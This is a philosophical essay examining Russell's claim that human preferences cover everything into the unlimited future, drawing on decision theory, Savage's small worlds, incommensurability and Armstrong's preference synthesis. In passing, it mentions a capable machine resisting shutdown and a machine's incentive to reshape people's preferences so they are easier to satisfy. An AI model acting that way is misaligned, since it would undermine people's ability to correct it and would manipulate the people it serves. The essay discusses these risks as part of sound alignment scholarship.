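# Whether human preferences can cover everything and reach into the unlimited future, and what follows for value learning

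## The claim, its parts and the terms it uses

Value learning is an approach to artificial intelligence in which a machine infers from evidence what people want and then acts on what it infers. In the more familiar approach, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the standard model in *Human Compatible* (2019), people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. Russell argues that this becomes dangerous as machines grow more capable, because people seldom state what they want completely and correctly, and a capable machine with a wrong objective has reason to resist being switched off. He proposes instead a machine whose only purpose is to give people what they prefer, and which has to find out what that is.

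The replacement rests on three principles, which Russell addresses to researchers rather than to machines. A machine built on them has a single objective, "to maximize the realization of human preferences". It starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it treats human behaviour as "the ultimate source of information" about them. Russell repeats the principles in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*.

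Two of Russell's explanations make the principles more ambitious than they look. On page 173 of the book, he says that the preferences he means are all-encompassing and "cover everything you might care about, arbitrarily far into the future". On page 201, he turns to the machine's initial uncertainty. A machine can never learn a person's real preferences if it rules them out in advance, so he tells designers, "Always allocate some probability, however small, to preferences that are logically possible." The scheme as he describes it requires both that people have preferences this extensive and that the machine be able to treat them as possible.

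A thought experiment explains the first gloss. You watch two films, each showing a life you might lead, in so much detail that watching it amounts to living it. You could then say which life you prefer, or that you are indifferent. This test is narrower than the gloss, because a film of your life stops when you die and leaves out most of what happens to everyone else. Yet Russell also holds that people's preferences extend to their children and grandchildren and to other people, now and in the future. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022), an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, puts the wider version in technical terms, equating human objectives with "our preferences among lotteries over complete futures". A complete future is a full description of how the world goes from now on, without an end date. The other terms come from decision theory.

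### Preferences, lotteries and utility

A preference, as the term is used here, is a person's ranking of one outcome above another, all things considered. Suppose Harriet, Russell's usual name for the human in his examples, has to choose between sausage, plain and pineapple pizzas, and she ranks sausage above plain and plain above pineapple. These preferences differ from likings, since she may like all three pizzas, and from choices, since she may pick up the wrong box. All her rankings together make up her preference order.

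Harriet's preference order is complete if, for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. It is transitive if, whenever she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she also ranks A at least as high as C. Incomplete preferences leave some pair of options unranked. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person has compared the two options and judged them equally good.

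A lottery is a gamble with known probabilities. From a person's choices among lotteries, we can learn how far apart outcomes are in her preferences, as well as how she ranks them. Suppose Harriet is offered a choice between plain pizza for certain and a lottery between sausage and pineapple, and the odds are varied until she is indifferent. If this happens when the chance of sausage is 70 per cent, and we assign 1 to sausage and 0 to pineapple, then plain gets 0.7. These numbers form a utility function, an assignment of numbers to outcomes whose expected value reproduces a person's preferences among lotteries.

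We can now use these numbers to predict how Harriet will choose between gambles she has not yet been offered. An even chance of sausage or plain has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. An 80 per cent chance of sausage with a 20 per cent chance of pineapple has an expected utility of 0.8, so Harriet should take the first gamble. This is because she values plain pizza the same as the 70–30 gamble. Replacing plain with that gamble turns the first option into an 85 per cent chance of sausage and a 15 per cent chance of pineapple, which is better than the second option.

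The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave this procedure an axiomatic basis in 1944. In its usual modern form, their theorem assumes that a person's preferences among lotteries satisfy completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Continuity requires that if A ranks above B and B above C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Without it, Harriet might have no point of indifference at 70 per cent or anywhere else. Independence requires that her preference between two lotteries stay the same when both are mixed, in the same proportion, with any third lottery. The substitution in the last paragraph relied on this condition. If all four conditions hold, there is a utility function such that Harriet prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Only the function's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so 0,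 70 and 100 would have worked as well as 0, 0.7 and 1.

The theorem applies to outcomes of any kind, from pizzas to complete futures. But one of its assumptions, which it does not prove, is that people's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options a person either prefers one or is indifferent. A single utility function cannot represent two options as unranked, because it assigns each a number, and two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When Russell presents the theorem to general readers, he illustrates it with transitivity and with monotonicity (of two lotteries over the same two prizes, a person prefers the one with the better chance of the better prize). His example of the two films assumes completeness, since the viewer always prefers one or is indifferent.

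Economists and AI researchers often make a further assumption about preferences over time, which Russell calls stationarity: if two futures begin with the same event and you prefer the first future, you still prefer it after that event has happened. He notes that the utility of a future must then be a sum of the rewards along the way, possibly discounted so that later rewards count for less. He does not regard stationarity as a requirement of rationality, and he points out that it rules out any change in preferences over time. This convenient way of extending utility to long horizons therefore assumes that preferences last.

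### How a machine would learn preferences

Harriet accepts the window seat an airline assigns her without checking the seat map for an aisle seat. Robbie, the robot in Russell's examples, watches her and can conclude that she probably has no strong preference for the aisle. To draw that conclusion, Robbie needs a prior, which is the set of probabilities it assigns to her possible preferences before it sees any evidence. Each observation then shifts probability towards the preferences that would have made her behaviour likely.

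In this example Harriet behaves as if Robbie were absent. In an assistance game, both of them act. The machine must maximise the human's payoff without knowing what it is, and the human may try to teach the machine. The smallest case in the book involves paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth between nothing and a dollar to Harriet, and a staple is worth the rest of the dollar. Robbie's prior is uniform over that range. Harriet first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, and Robbie then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. In the game's only equilibrium, Harriet makes one of each if she values a paperclip at between 44.6 and 55.4 cents, and otherwise makes two of whichever she values more. Robbie makes 50 of each if she made one of each, and otherwise makes 90 of the item she chose. He never learns the exact value, but he makes the same choice he would have made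 if he had known it. A machine can therefore serve someone well in a particular decision with only a rough idea of her utility function. Russell uses a companion model, the off-switch game, to show that this kind of uncertainty also gives the machine a reason to let people switch it off.

The result is worse when Robbie's prior leaves out the truth. Suppose he is sure that a paperclip is worth between 25 and 75 cents to Harriet, but the true figure is 12. He offers her four paperclips for one staple, and she refuses. Under every hypothesis he considers, her refusal is a mistake, since four paperclips are worth at least a dollar and a staple at most 75 cents. The mistake is smallest if a paperclip is worth 25 cents, so each refusal shifts his belief towards that figure. Eventually he becomes certain of the wrong value and is no longer inclined to ask. This is misspecification, which occurs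 when the truth is not among the hypotheses the machine considers. The safeguard is a prior with full support, which gives every region of possible preferences a probability above zero.

Full support is easy to achieve when the preference is a single number. Russell suggests a bell curve that stretches from minus to plus infinity, which allows even for a Harriet who would pay to get rid of staples. (Each exact value on such a curve has probability zero, which is why the definition is stated in terms of regions.) But a single number can't describe Harriet's preferences if she values paperclips at 12 cents on weekdays and 80 cents at weekends. She might also care about the colour of the sky, while Robbie's list of climate concerns includes sea level, temperature and rainfall but not colour. Robbie would then turn the sky orange for a slight improvement in the others. Russell proposes a prior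 that allows for an unbounded number of unknown attributes, which the machine can bring in when Harriet's decisions make no sense without them. In 2019 he knew of no working example of this approach.

The demand is more than an ideal, because it bears on a basic result about assistance games. Russell states that a robot that solves an assistance game has nonnegative value to humans, given certain assumptions about the support and bias of the robot's prior.

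### What Russell concedes

Russell acknowledges that a preference is "an idealization that fails to match reality in several ways". People systematically break the axioms. Someone might prefer plain pizza to pineapple, sausage to plain, and pineapple to sausage, so whichever of the three the robot brings, they would rather have another. A machine can satisfy only the consistent part of such preferences, such as wanting some pizza rather than none.

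People also do not know their own preferences. His example is the durian, a fruit that some people rank above all others and some compare to sewage. He deliberately avoided trying it before the book came out, and he could not tell by thinking about it whether he would like it. He distinguishes this ignorance from a limit on computation. Shown two positions in the board game Go, he cannot say which he prefers because he cannot work out where each one leads. Real choices tend to involve both problems, along with poorly described options. For example, a school-leaver choosing between "librarian" and "coal miner" knows little about her own tastes and even less about the future of the local mine.

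All of this concerns what a person knows about her preferences, and it does little to weaken the proposal. Russell maintains that an answer exists, fixed by who the person is now, even if she cannot give it, and *Human Compatible* cites algorithms that let Harriet learn about her preferences while Robbie does. The durian is a favourable case, though, because one bite settles the question. Nobody can sample a complete future, and Russell claims only that "in many cases" a clear preference would emerge before the films were over, whereas completeness requires a preference or indifference in every case.

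Changes in preferences are harder to account for. Newborn infants lack the preferences of adults, so preferences must form somehow, and they keep changing. Russell distinguishes an update, in which Harriet learns more about what she already prefers, from a change proper, which no evidence about her preferences explains. He sees no obvious rational basis for a change proper, because if Harriet prefers A to B, she seems to have no reason to undergo an experience that will make her choose B. He also asks, without answering, whether a machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average over time. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* adds the concern that a machine may have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy.

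Russell assumes, at a minimum, that people have "roughly coherent and more-or-less stable preferences about the future"; otherwise, he writes, the idea of a beneficial machine has no meaning. For avoiding catastrophe he assumes even less, only that adults can recognise a catastrophic future when someone describes it in detail. The all-encompassing claim could therefore be false without invalidating the whole programme.

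### Five questions and the evidence for them

The claim combines several things that can be true or false separately:

1. Scope: does every outcome figure in a person's preferences at all?
2. Completeness: does the person rank every pair of outcomes, or hold them equal?
3. Horizon: do the preferences reach outcomes at every date, however distant?
4. Stability: do they last long enough for a machine to learn them and act on them?
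5. The prior: can a machine give some probability to every candidate preference?

Harriet might rank each of two careers above unemployment but have no ranking between the two careers. Her preferences would then satisfy scope but violate completeness. She might have complete preferences about the next fifty years and none about the year 10,000. Her preferences might also be complete today but change by next spring.

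Philosophical argument bears mainly on the first three questions. One good counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every outcome or every pair. Argument can also challenge the assumptions behind the claim, as in the statistician Leonard Savage's distinction between the small world of an actual decision and the whole world. But argument cannot show how common the counterexamples are. A pair of outcomes that cannot be compared may be a rare exception or may be typical of the decisions people would hand to a machine. On stability, argument can help decide which of a person's successive preferences should count, but it cannot establish how fast they change.

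Theorems can show that certain conditions on preferences over an endless future cannot all hold at once, or that no prior of a given kind exists. They can also establish what an ideal observer could learn from behaviour. They are the most direct evidence on the fifth question, but they are not evidence about whether any actual person meets their conditions.

Laboratory experiments observe actual people, at small scale. If subjects fail to rank modest prizes consistently, that counts against completeness or transitivity as universal claims, but consistent rankings show little about complete futures, which no experimenter can offer. An ordinary choice experiment can also make incomplete preferences look complete, because a subject who has to pick one of two options will pick one whether or not she ranks them. Experimenters can repeat a question later, which gives some evidence on stability,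 usually over short periods.

For longer spans, the evidence comes from surveys and markets. Repeated interviews with the same people show whether their answers persist, and prices of assets that pay out far in the future indicate how much weight buyers give to distant benefits. Both kinds of evidence are indirect, because a respondent may make up an answer on the spot, and a price depends on who trades and what they expect of interest rates and resale. Neither can measure preferences over an unlimited future, since every contract and questionnaire is limited to finite dates.

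Tests of learning systems address the fifth question from the practical side by examining whether a machine with a particular prior recovers the preferences behind the behaviour it observes, and what it does when the truth lies outside its hypotheses. They are weaker evidence about people. In a simulated test, the experimenter writes the "true" preferences into the simulated human, so success shows that the machine can learn a utility function where one exists. Researchers testing real users have no preset preferences to check against, so they have to judge success by further choices or ratings from the same people.

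## Philosophical arguments on whether preferences can cover everything

Harriet has thought about almost none of the things that could happen. If a preference were a comparison a person has made, her preferences would not cover everything. Anyone who claims that they do must therefore explain how she can prefer one outcome to another without having thought of either.

### Preferring what one has never considered

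In *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012), the philosopher Daniel Hausman argues that preferences, as economists use the term, are total subjective comparative evaluations. They are comparative because they rank alternatives, subjective because they rank them as the person understands them, and total because they take in every consideration the person finds relevant. If Harriet ranks two jobs by salary but also cares about the commute, her salary ranking is only partial. A total evaluation may still be careless or ill informed, and parts of it may rest on a whim.

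An evaluation can be "total", meaning that it takes in everything a person cares about, without her preferences being "complete", meaning that they cover every pair of alternatives. Harriet's evaluation of two jobs can take in everything she cares about even if she has no evaluation of two others. Hausman treats completeness as an idealisation, which is reasonable for a car buyer with a shortlist but hopeless for all possible alternatives.

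Hausman's account does contain a reason to take wide scope seriously, though. Whether Harriet prefers two scoops of ice cream to one depends on what she ate for dinner and whether she is on a diet. To state a preference that holds whatever the circumstances, we have to include the circumstances in the options. Once the options include everything relevant, they are complete states of the world. Decision theorists therefore need preferences over whole worlds even to describe a taste for ice cream consistently, but this is weak evidence that Harriet has such preferences. Erik Angner argues in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018) that preferences in economics need no explicit definition of the kind Hausman gives, and that Hausman has instead produced a useful model of the theory.

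A better argument for wide scope treats preferences as dispositions. A glass can be fragile even if nobody ever drops it, and Harriet might likewise be disposed to rank outcomes she will never consider. The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2025) takes this view in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, defining a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. For example, he has never had to run from a scorpion in his bedroom, but he values not having one there. He is equally confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, values this too, because a scorpion threatens health and he has good reason to think the cousin values health.

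De Font-Reaulx turns this into a formula. An outcome's value is what it is worth in itself plus the difference it makes to the other things the person values. In his example, Miriam wants to avoid flu and could get vaccinated. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and its absence 0, and she puts her risk at 10 per cent with the vaccine and 40 per cent without it. Her expected values are then −1 and −4, so the vaccination is worth 3 to her. An observer who knows her beliefs and how much she dislikes flu can work this out before anyone offers her the vaccine. The same reasoning explains why we can tell that people would hate a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

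A few basic values can cover a very large number of unfamiliar outcomes in this way. But the calculation is useful because people are uncertain about what leads to what, and a complete description of a future leaves nothing uncertain, including whether Miriam catches flu. Her preference then depends only on how much she cares about each thing she values for its own sake and how those concerns combine. The formula adds them up, but it cannot determine whether something in a very strange future counts as friendship or health.

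### Two societies a thousand years away

Suppose someone asks Harriet to rank two societies that might exist in a thousand years. In Towns, ten billion people live for about a century each, in families, and elect their governments. In Camps, the same number live as slaves and go hungry. Harriet immediately ranks Towns above Camps, even though both are a thousand years away. She had never considered either society, but it would be perverse to deny that she preferred Towns before she was asked.

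Another option is Confluence, where minds join and divide as they like. Nobody there dies, because whatever a mind knew survives in the minds it joins, but no mind remains a separate person for more than a few days. Harriet may think of her late father and choose Confluence if the questioner begins with the end of death, but she may think of a massacre and choose Towns if the questioner begins by saying that every separate person disappears within a week.

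Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, describes this pattern in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). His example is a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to rule like an authoritarian. People can see this as tyranny, which they should resist, or as normal democracy, which they should endure and change by democratic means. Their choice depends a good deal on the order in which they hear the facts. Armstrong concludes that "people don't actually have preferences here", because they have never considered such a situation.

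That reason would also rule out Harriet's preference about Camps, which she had never considered either. The better reason to doubt that she has a preference is that her ranking may depend on how the futures are described. If every fair description of two futures led her to the same ranking, we could attribute a preference to her on the same grounds that we call the undropped glass fragile. But if fair descriptions lead her to opposite rankings, she has a different disposition for each description, and we have no better reason to call one her preference than the other. The same problem arises with ordinary goods, since experimenters have found people forming preferences about them while answering questions.

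A defender can reply that the descriptions were too short, and that something like the two films in *Human Compatible* would make Harriet's answers agree. But one year in the lives of ten billion people contains ten billion years of experience. Any film Harriet could finish would show only a tiny part of it, and someone would have to choose which part. So there is probably no fact about how Harriet, as she is, would rank Towns and Confluence in full, but at most a fact about how some enlarged version of her would.

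### Small worlds and the grand world

Leonard Savage met the same difficulty in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which extended expected utility to choices in which people must supply their own probabilities. In his theory, a state of the world is a description that omits no relevant aspect, and consequences can include "anything at all about which the person could possibly be concerned" (quoted in Modica 1991, *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*). This is close to Russell's phrase about everything you might care about. Taken literally, Savage's definitions imply that a person has "only one decision to make in his whole life", namely how to live.

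Savage called this grand decision "highly unrealistic" and said he wrote about it with tongue in cheek. People actually decide in small worlds, which are larger worlds with some distinctions between states ignored. For example, someone choosing between two cars may treat them as simple prizes, although each is a gamble on breakdowns, accidents and the price of petrol.

In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, the economist Ken Binmore (2017) explains why Savage thought his theory fit only for small worlds. The axioms require only consistency, but achieving it takes work. When Savage learned that his own answers to a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais were inconsistent, he revised them until they agreed. On Binmore's reading, a person should likewise imagine everything she might later learn, note her snap judgement in each case, and adjust these judgements until they are consistent.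 In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore uses two proverbs from Savage to distinguish small worlds from large ones. A world is small if you can always look before you leap, and large if there are bridges you cannot cross until you come to them. Savage thought it "preposterous" to apply the theory in a large world. Binmore is writing about beliefs, but rankings of complete futures would need at least as much adjustment.

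Savage hoped that small decisions would reproduce the grand one in miniature, but he had trouble showing that they do. For example, Harriet bets on whether prices will double next year. She thinks this is as likely as not, and a pound will be worth half as much to her if it happens. A bet that pays *x* pounds if prices double and *y* pounds if they don't is therefore worth ½ × *x*/2 + ½ × *y*, or *x*/4 + *y*/2. The weights on *x* and *y* are in the ratio 1 to 2. Someone who valued every pound equally and gave doubling a one-in-three chance would make the same choices. So an observer who treats pounds as final prizes will misread Harriet's beliefs, even though her bets are consistent.

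To discover the mistake, the observer has to look beyond the bets to what Harriet does with the money, and even that wider view may be incomplete. Savage found his account of when a small world agrees with the grand one "incapable of verification without taking the grand world much too seriously". In a letter to the economist Robert Aumann, which Modica also quotes, he wrote that an ultimate analysis of consequences probably "does not exist". Orderly choices within a small world therefore don't establish that a ranking of complete futures lies behind them. The same caution applies to the game with paperclips and staples. Binmore exempts game theory from his criticism because a game is a small world almost by definition.

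Russell accepts a good part of this. In an October 2019 interview, he said his real decision problem was choosing which commands to send to some 600 muscles to do best "until the heat death of the universe". He called that completely impossible to work out, and said that we always live in what Savage called a small world, where a hierarchy of commitments keeps our decisions manageable. For example, he had written a book and therefore agreed to an interview, so he was answering questions rather than considering whether to set fire to the building for the insurance money.

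Russell counts this as the biggest human deviation from rationality. In his view, the obstacle is calculation, as with the Go positions he could not rank, and that is no reason to deny that people have preferences. But a Go player can recognise a win when he sees one, while Harriet would still have difficulty with Confluence even if a machine did all the calculation and told her what each society was like.

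Modica shows that a person could have orderly preferences that don't rest on a grand world. In the standard theory, an act that yields the same outcome in every state is as good as that outcome. Modica drops this assumption for a person who suspects that her list of states is incomplete. For her, an act that is expected to bring something good is worth less than the good thing, since unforeseen events may spoil it, and an act that is expected to bring something bad is less bad than the bad thing. In his model, an act's distance from a neutral point is the outcome's distance multiplied by a number between 0 and 1, which reflects how far the person trusts her description of the world. Few people could put that number much above zero for the year 3000, so their plans for that year would be almost equal in value.

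### When new possibilities come into view

Being unaware of a possibility is different from thinking it unlikely. In a 2013 paper, the economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule, which they call reverse Bayesianism, for what should happen when a person becomes aware of a new possibility. In ordinary Bayesian updating, a person rules out possibilities and divides their probability among the remaining ones in proportion. In reverse Bayesianism, she moves probability from the old possibilities to the new one in proportion, so the ratios among the old ones stay the same. Her attitudes to gambles over the outcomes she already knew also stay the same.

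Even such an orderly change can reverse a ranking. Suppose that Harriet has somehow settled on a value of 70 for Confluence. She can think of two outcomes for Towns, flourishing (worth 100, with a probability of 60 per cent) and stagnation (worth 40, with a probability of 40 per cent). Towns is then worth 76, and she prefers it. A friend points out that Towns could become a caste system, which Harriet values at 0 and gives a probability of 10 per cent. The other probabilities fall to 54 and 36 per cent, and the value of Towns falls to 68.4. She now prefers Confluence, although she has not revised any of her earlier values.

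Someone who believes preferences are complete can accept this without giving up that belief, because Harriet's ranking of the detailed outcomes is intact and only her ranking of two vague descriptions has changed. This reply works here because she already had views about castes. Karni and Vierø's rule does not specify what a new outcome is worth to her, so she has to assign it a value when she becomes aware of it. If the new outcome had been as strange as Confluence, she might have had no value to assign.

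The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty* (2021), reject the rule as a general requirement, because becoming aware of one possibility can give a person reason to reassess the others. The thought of castes might remind Harriet how often settled societies stop changing, and she could then reasonably shift probability from flourishing to stagnation. Binmore goes further, writing that "anything might happen" once a person thinks again. Someone with limited time will examine the most likely possibilities first, and she would be foolish not to reconsider when something she neglected comes up.

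Some decisions can be made well despite what a person is unaware of. In *Bounded rationality and small worlds*, Grant and Quiggin (2008) look for conditions under which the propositions a person is aware of separate from those she is unaware of, so that her present view is an adequate small world for the decision. Choosing a pizza plausibly meets such conditions. In a choice between societies a thousand years away, most of what matters is likely to be among the propositions she is unaware of.

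### What Harriet would want if she knew more

One way to fill the gaps is to ask what Harriet would want if she were better informed. In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, used this idea to propose a goal for a powerful AI, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, and it would act where those wishes agree.

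In easy cases, this procedure finds a preference the person already had. De Font-Reaulx mentions a person who values smoking only because he falsely believes that it hardly affects his health. Once he learns the truth, he stops wanting to smoke. His concern for his health has not changed, but he has learned what it implies about smoking.

Confluence is harder, for reasons that two philosophers raised against the related theory that a person's good is whatever she would want for herself with full information. David Sobel (1994) asked how anyone could acquire that information. To compare lives properly, she must know what each is like from the inside. But some lives involve ignorance of the alternatives, and someone who remembers a dozen other lives cannot experience a sheltered one as the person living it does. If she forgets the other lives while she lives this one, she must later remember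 all of them at once. Connie Rosati (1995) asked why Harriet should defer to a mind that could do this. It would need a character of its own to reach any verdict, someone would have to choose that character, and Harriet might not recognise the result as her own point of view.

Both objections apply to a person's preferences as well as to her good. Imagine that one improved version of Harriet studies Confluence from outside for a century and prefers Towns, while another spends the century inside and prefers Confluence. Each knows something that the other doesn't. Unless the present Harriet already favours one of these ways of learning, nothing about her determines which verdict is hers, so whoever picks the procedure creates the preference. Yudkowsky anticipated something like this, using the word "spread" for extrapolations that scatter in different directions, and he wanted the machine to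 hold back where they do. The precaution is sensible, and in proposing it he concedes that extrapolation will sometimes give no definite answer.

Armstrong distrusts idealisation even when it converges. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he criticises reflective equilibrium, the state in which a person's preferences agree with one another and with her preferences about what to prefer. A person can move arbitrarily far from her starting point before reaching it, and someone who has very simple preferences or is indifferent to everything reaches it easily. If people with very different preferences arrive at similar endpoints, Armstrong suspects that the process has discarded most of what they cared about. A philosopher who believes in moral truth would take the same convergence as a sign of discovery, so convergence alone cannot settle whether the procedure discovered the shared values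 or produced them.

### Building a utility function out of fragments

Armstrong acknowledges that his alternative is a construction. He begins with partial preferences, each of which belongs to a small mental model. For instance, a person planning a trip to the cinema would rather take a friend. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend, and the rest of the universe could be almost anything without affecting it. Armstrong uses people's mental models because he and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour does not reveal preferences without assumptions about rationality. His procedure would then weight the partial preferences, extend them to unfamiliar situations and combine them into one utility function. It would adjust the weights according to the person's views about her own preferences.

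The extension has to supply most of the complete ranking. Armstrong's formal version, *Toy model piece 1 partial preferences revisited*, describes sensible partial preferences as orderings within separate sets of worlds. Suppose Harriet ranks the two worlds in each of ten separate pairs. Her rankings settle 10 of the 190 comparisons among the twenty worlds. Even if we rule out ties, about 2.4 quadrillion complete rankings are consistent with these. Assuming that she treats similar worlds similarly would eliminate most of them, but somebody has to decide which worlds count as similar.

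Critics have focused on this step. One criticism is that a person who values happy experiences knows how to apply that value to her friends and perhaps to her dog, but to apply it to every possible universe she would need to know which physical systems have experiences. That is an unsolved philosophical problem, and grouping similar preferences won't solve it. Another is that once designers have chosen a procedure and a model of the person, they have no further "actual" preferences to check the output against. Armstrong largely agrees. He wants an adequate synthesis rather than an ideal one, and he writes down as many of his choices as he can so that others can dispute them.

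In the Future of Life Institute interview, he also defends making a single utility function the goal. Someone without one might trade chocolate mousse for cherry pie and cherry pie for maple pie, and what she ends up with would depend on the order of the offers. The interviewer, Lucas Perry, objects that the wish to avoid this is itself a preference, and that a person might be content to let the order determine what she gets. Armstrong replies that a utility function can represent that attitude too, if it depends on the order in which she sees things. The reply is correct, but it weakens the case for thinking that Harriet already has such a function, because if a utility function can represent almost any pattern of behaviour, we learn little about her from the fact that one fits.

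Armstrong's safeguard is that moderate changes to the procedure should not lead to disaster. We can test this on the three societies. Suppose Harriet's fragments concern only freedom from death and lasting companionship, and she scores each society from 0 to 10 on both.

| Society | Freedom from death | Lasting companionship | Sum | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towns | 3 | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Confluence | 10 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
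| Camps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By default, Armstrong adds up preferences about the world. He combines preferences about a person's own identity more cautiously, so that she does not lose too much on any of them. Taking the lower of the two scores is an extreme version of that caution. Confluence comes first if we add the scores, and Towns comes first if we take the lower one. Harriet's scores are the same in both cases, so the choice of rule decides which of them comes first. Camps comes last either way, and would under any rule on which more freedom from death and more companionship both make a society better, so her fragments had already determined its place.

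Armstrong's practical advice fits this result. He has no objection to a future like *Star Trek*'s, where the technology is fantastic but people still face choices we understand. He would avoid futures where our moral categories break down, because he thinks they are more likely to bring a large loss than a large gain. A machine that followed this advice could leave Towns and Confluence unranked. It would still need a way to tell where Harriet's preferences run out, and a single utility function cannot record that.

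## Philosophical arguments on whether any two outcomes can be compared

Some pairs of outcomes are hard to rank even when both are familiar. In 1986, the philosopher Joseph Raz gave the example of a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better than the other, and they don't seem equally good either. If Harriet has preferences like this, completeness fails even for ordinary career choices, before we consider societies a thousand years away.

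### The small-improvement argument

Suppose Harriet knows a good deal about both careers and has thought about them for months. The argument against completeness has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Harriet does not prefer law to music, and she does not prefer music to law.
2. She prefers law with an extra £500 a year to law without it.
3. She does not prefer law with the extra £500 to music.
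4. So she was not indifferent between law and music, and she has no ranking of the two.

If Harriet had been indifferent, any improvement to the law job would have made her prefer it. Instead she is as undecided as before. A rise of £100,000 might well settle the matter, so she stays undecided over a range of salaries, whereas for an indifferent person the range would be a single salary.

Raz compared how good the careers are. The version about preferences is older, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*. Savage hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published it in 1958, crediting Howard Raiffa.

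The argument relies on transitivity. If Harriet's preferences were complete and the three premises were true, she would rank music at least as high as the improved law job, the improved law job above the original one, and the original one level with music. These rankings form a circle, so keeping completeness means accepting that her preferences are inconsistent. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, identify the exact rationality conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that these arguments need not threaten the possibility of rational choice, and arguably do so only if the underlying relation is complete. Harriet can still choose sensibly with incomplete preferences by taking an option that is not worse than any other.

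### Four explanations of the hard choice

Perhaps Harriet has a ranking but doesn't know what it is. Russell treats the durian this way, and this explanation is often right about careers, because few people know what twenty years in an orchestra would be like. But it has to hold for every hard choice, including those where the person is well informed. There would have to be an exact salary, perhaps £61,317, at which law overtakes music in her ranking. The philosopher Ruth Chang finds such precision hard to believe. In *Are Hard Cases Vague Cases?*, she asks whether there is always a truth about whether one more dollar makes a banking career better than a career in interior design, a truth "we are too stupid to discover". If Harriet's answers vary with the day and the wording, it is hard to say what fact about her would determine the exact salary.

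The philosopher John Broome attributes hard choices to vagueness. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs doesn't settle the matter. "Better than" may have borderline cases too. "A better career" could have several precise meanings. Under each, one career is better or the two are equal, but nothing determines which meaning we intend. Broome also argues, using a premise called the collapsing principle, that vagueness and genuine incommensurability cannot coexist. Critics have produced many counterexamples to the principle, and Luke Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, defends the vagueness view without it.

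Chang replies that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulation. Once we decide to call a man bald, there is nothing left to find out. But if Harriet stipulates that law is the better career, the question of how the two careers compare is still open. This is a good objection to treating the problem as one about words, but it is less decisive against the claim that Harriet's preferences themselves are vague, since deciding in favour of law may change what she prefers.

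Raz's own explanation is that the two careers are incommensurable, meaning it is false that either is better and false that they are equal. He thinks some relationships depend on refusing to compare. For example, someone offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month is typically indignant. Raz holds that a person who treats companionship and money as comparable is not capable of that kind of companionship. He doesn't conclude that companionship ranks above money, because then anyone who gave it up for money would be acting against reason.

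Chang thinks Raz is too quick to conclude that two things cannot be compared. In her view, two things that are neither better, worse nor equal can still be comparable by being "on a par". She defends this view in *The possibility of parity* (2002) with her chaining argument. Suppose a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, runs from Michelangelo down to one who is plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang argues that a small difference in creativity cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each earlier sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

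*Heaps and Chains* (Elson 2014) objects that the chaining argument exploits the vagueness of "comparable with". The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into a non-heap. The objection seems right, but parity could still exist even if this argument for it fails.

These explanations have different consequences for a machine trying to learn Harriet's preferences. If she is ignorant, there is a complete ranking to discover. If her preferences are vague, every way of making them precise yields a complete ranking, but none of these rankings is hers. If the careers are incommensurable or on a par for her, the machine should record that she does not rank them.

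However, arguments about value do not automatically apply to preferences. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz proposes that two things are on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one. On this view, Harriet could reasonably prefer law and her sister could reasonably prefer music, and both could have complete preferences. The small-improvement argument can therefore refute completeness only if it is about what Harriet prefers, as Luce's version was. Experiments are needed to find out how many people are undecided in this way.

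### What replaces the utility function

The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that much of expected utility theory survives without completeness, the assumption that a person can rank any two options. There is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whichever option she prefers. But it also assigns numbers to options she leaves unranked, so we can't recover her preferences from it. In 2004, Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem with a set of utility functions. The person ranks one lottery at least as high as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as high an expected utility. She leaves two lotteries unranked when one function gives the first a higher expected utility and another gives the second a higher one.

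Two functions are enough for her careers. One gives more weight to income and security, the other to playing music.

| | Law | Law with £500 more | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income function | 80 | 82 | 50 |
| Playing function | 30 | 32 | 90 |

Harriet's preferences fit the pattern in the small-improvement argument. She prefers the improved law job to the original because both functions rank it higher, but the two functions rank music and law differently, whether or not the law job is improved.

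A single function cannot leave a pair unranked. Equal numbers can't represent the lack of a preference either, as *Why Not Subagents?* explains with pizza toppings. Music would need the same number as each of the two law jobs, but those jobs need different numbers because Harriet prefers one to the other. Averaging the functions doesn't help, because every choice of weights yields a complete ranking and nothing about Harriet determines the weights. With equal weights, law gets 55 and music 70, but with 70 per cent of the weight on income, law gets 65 and music 62.

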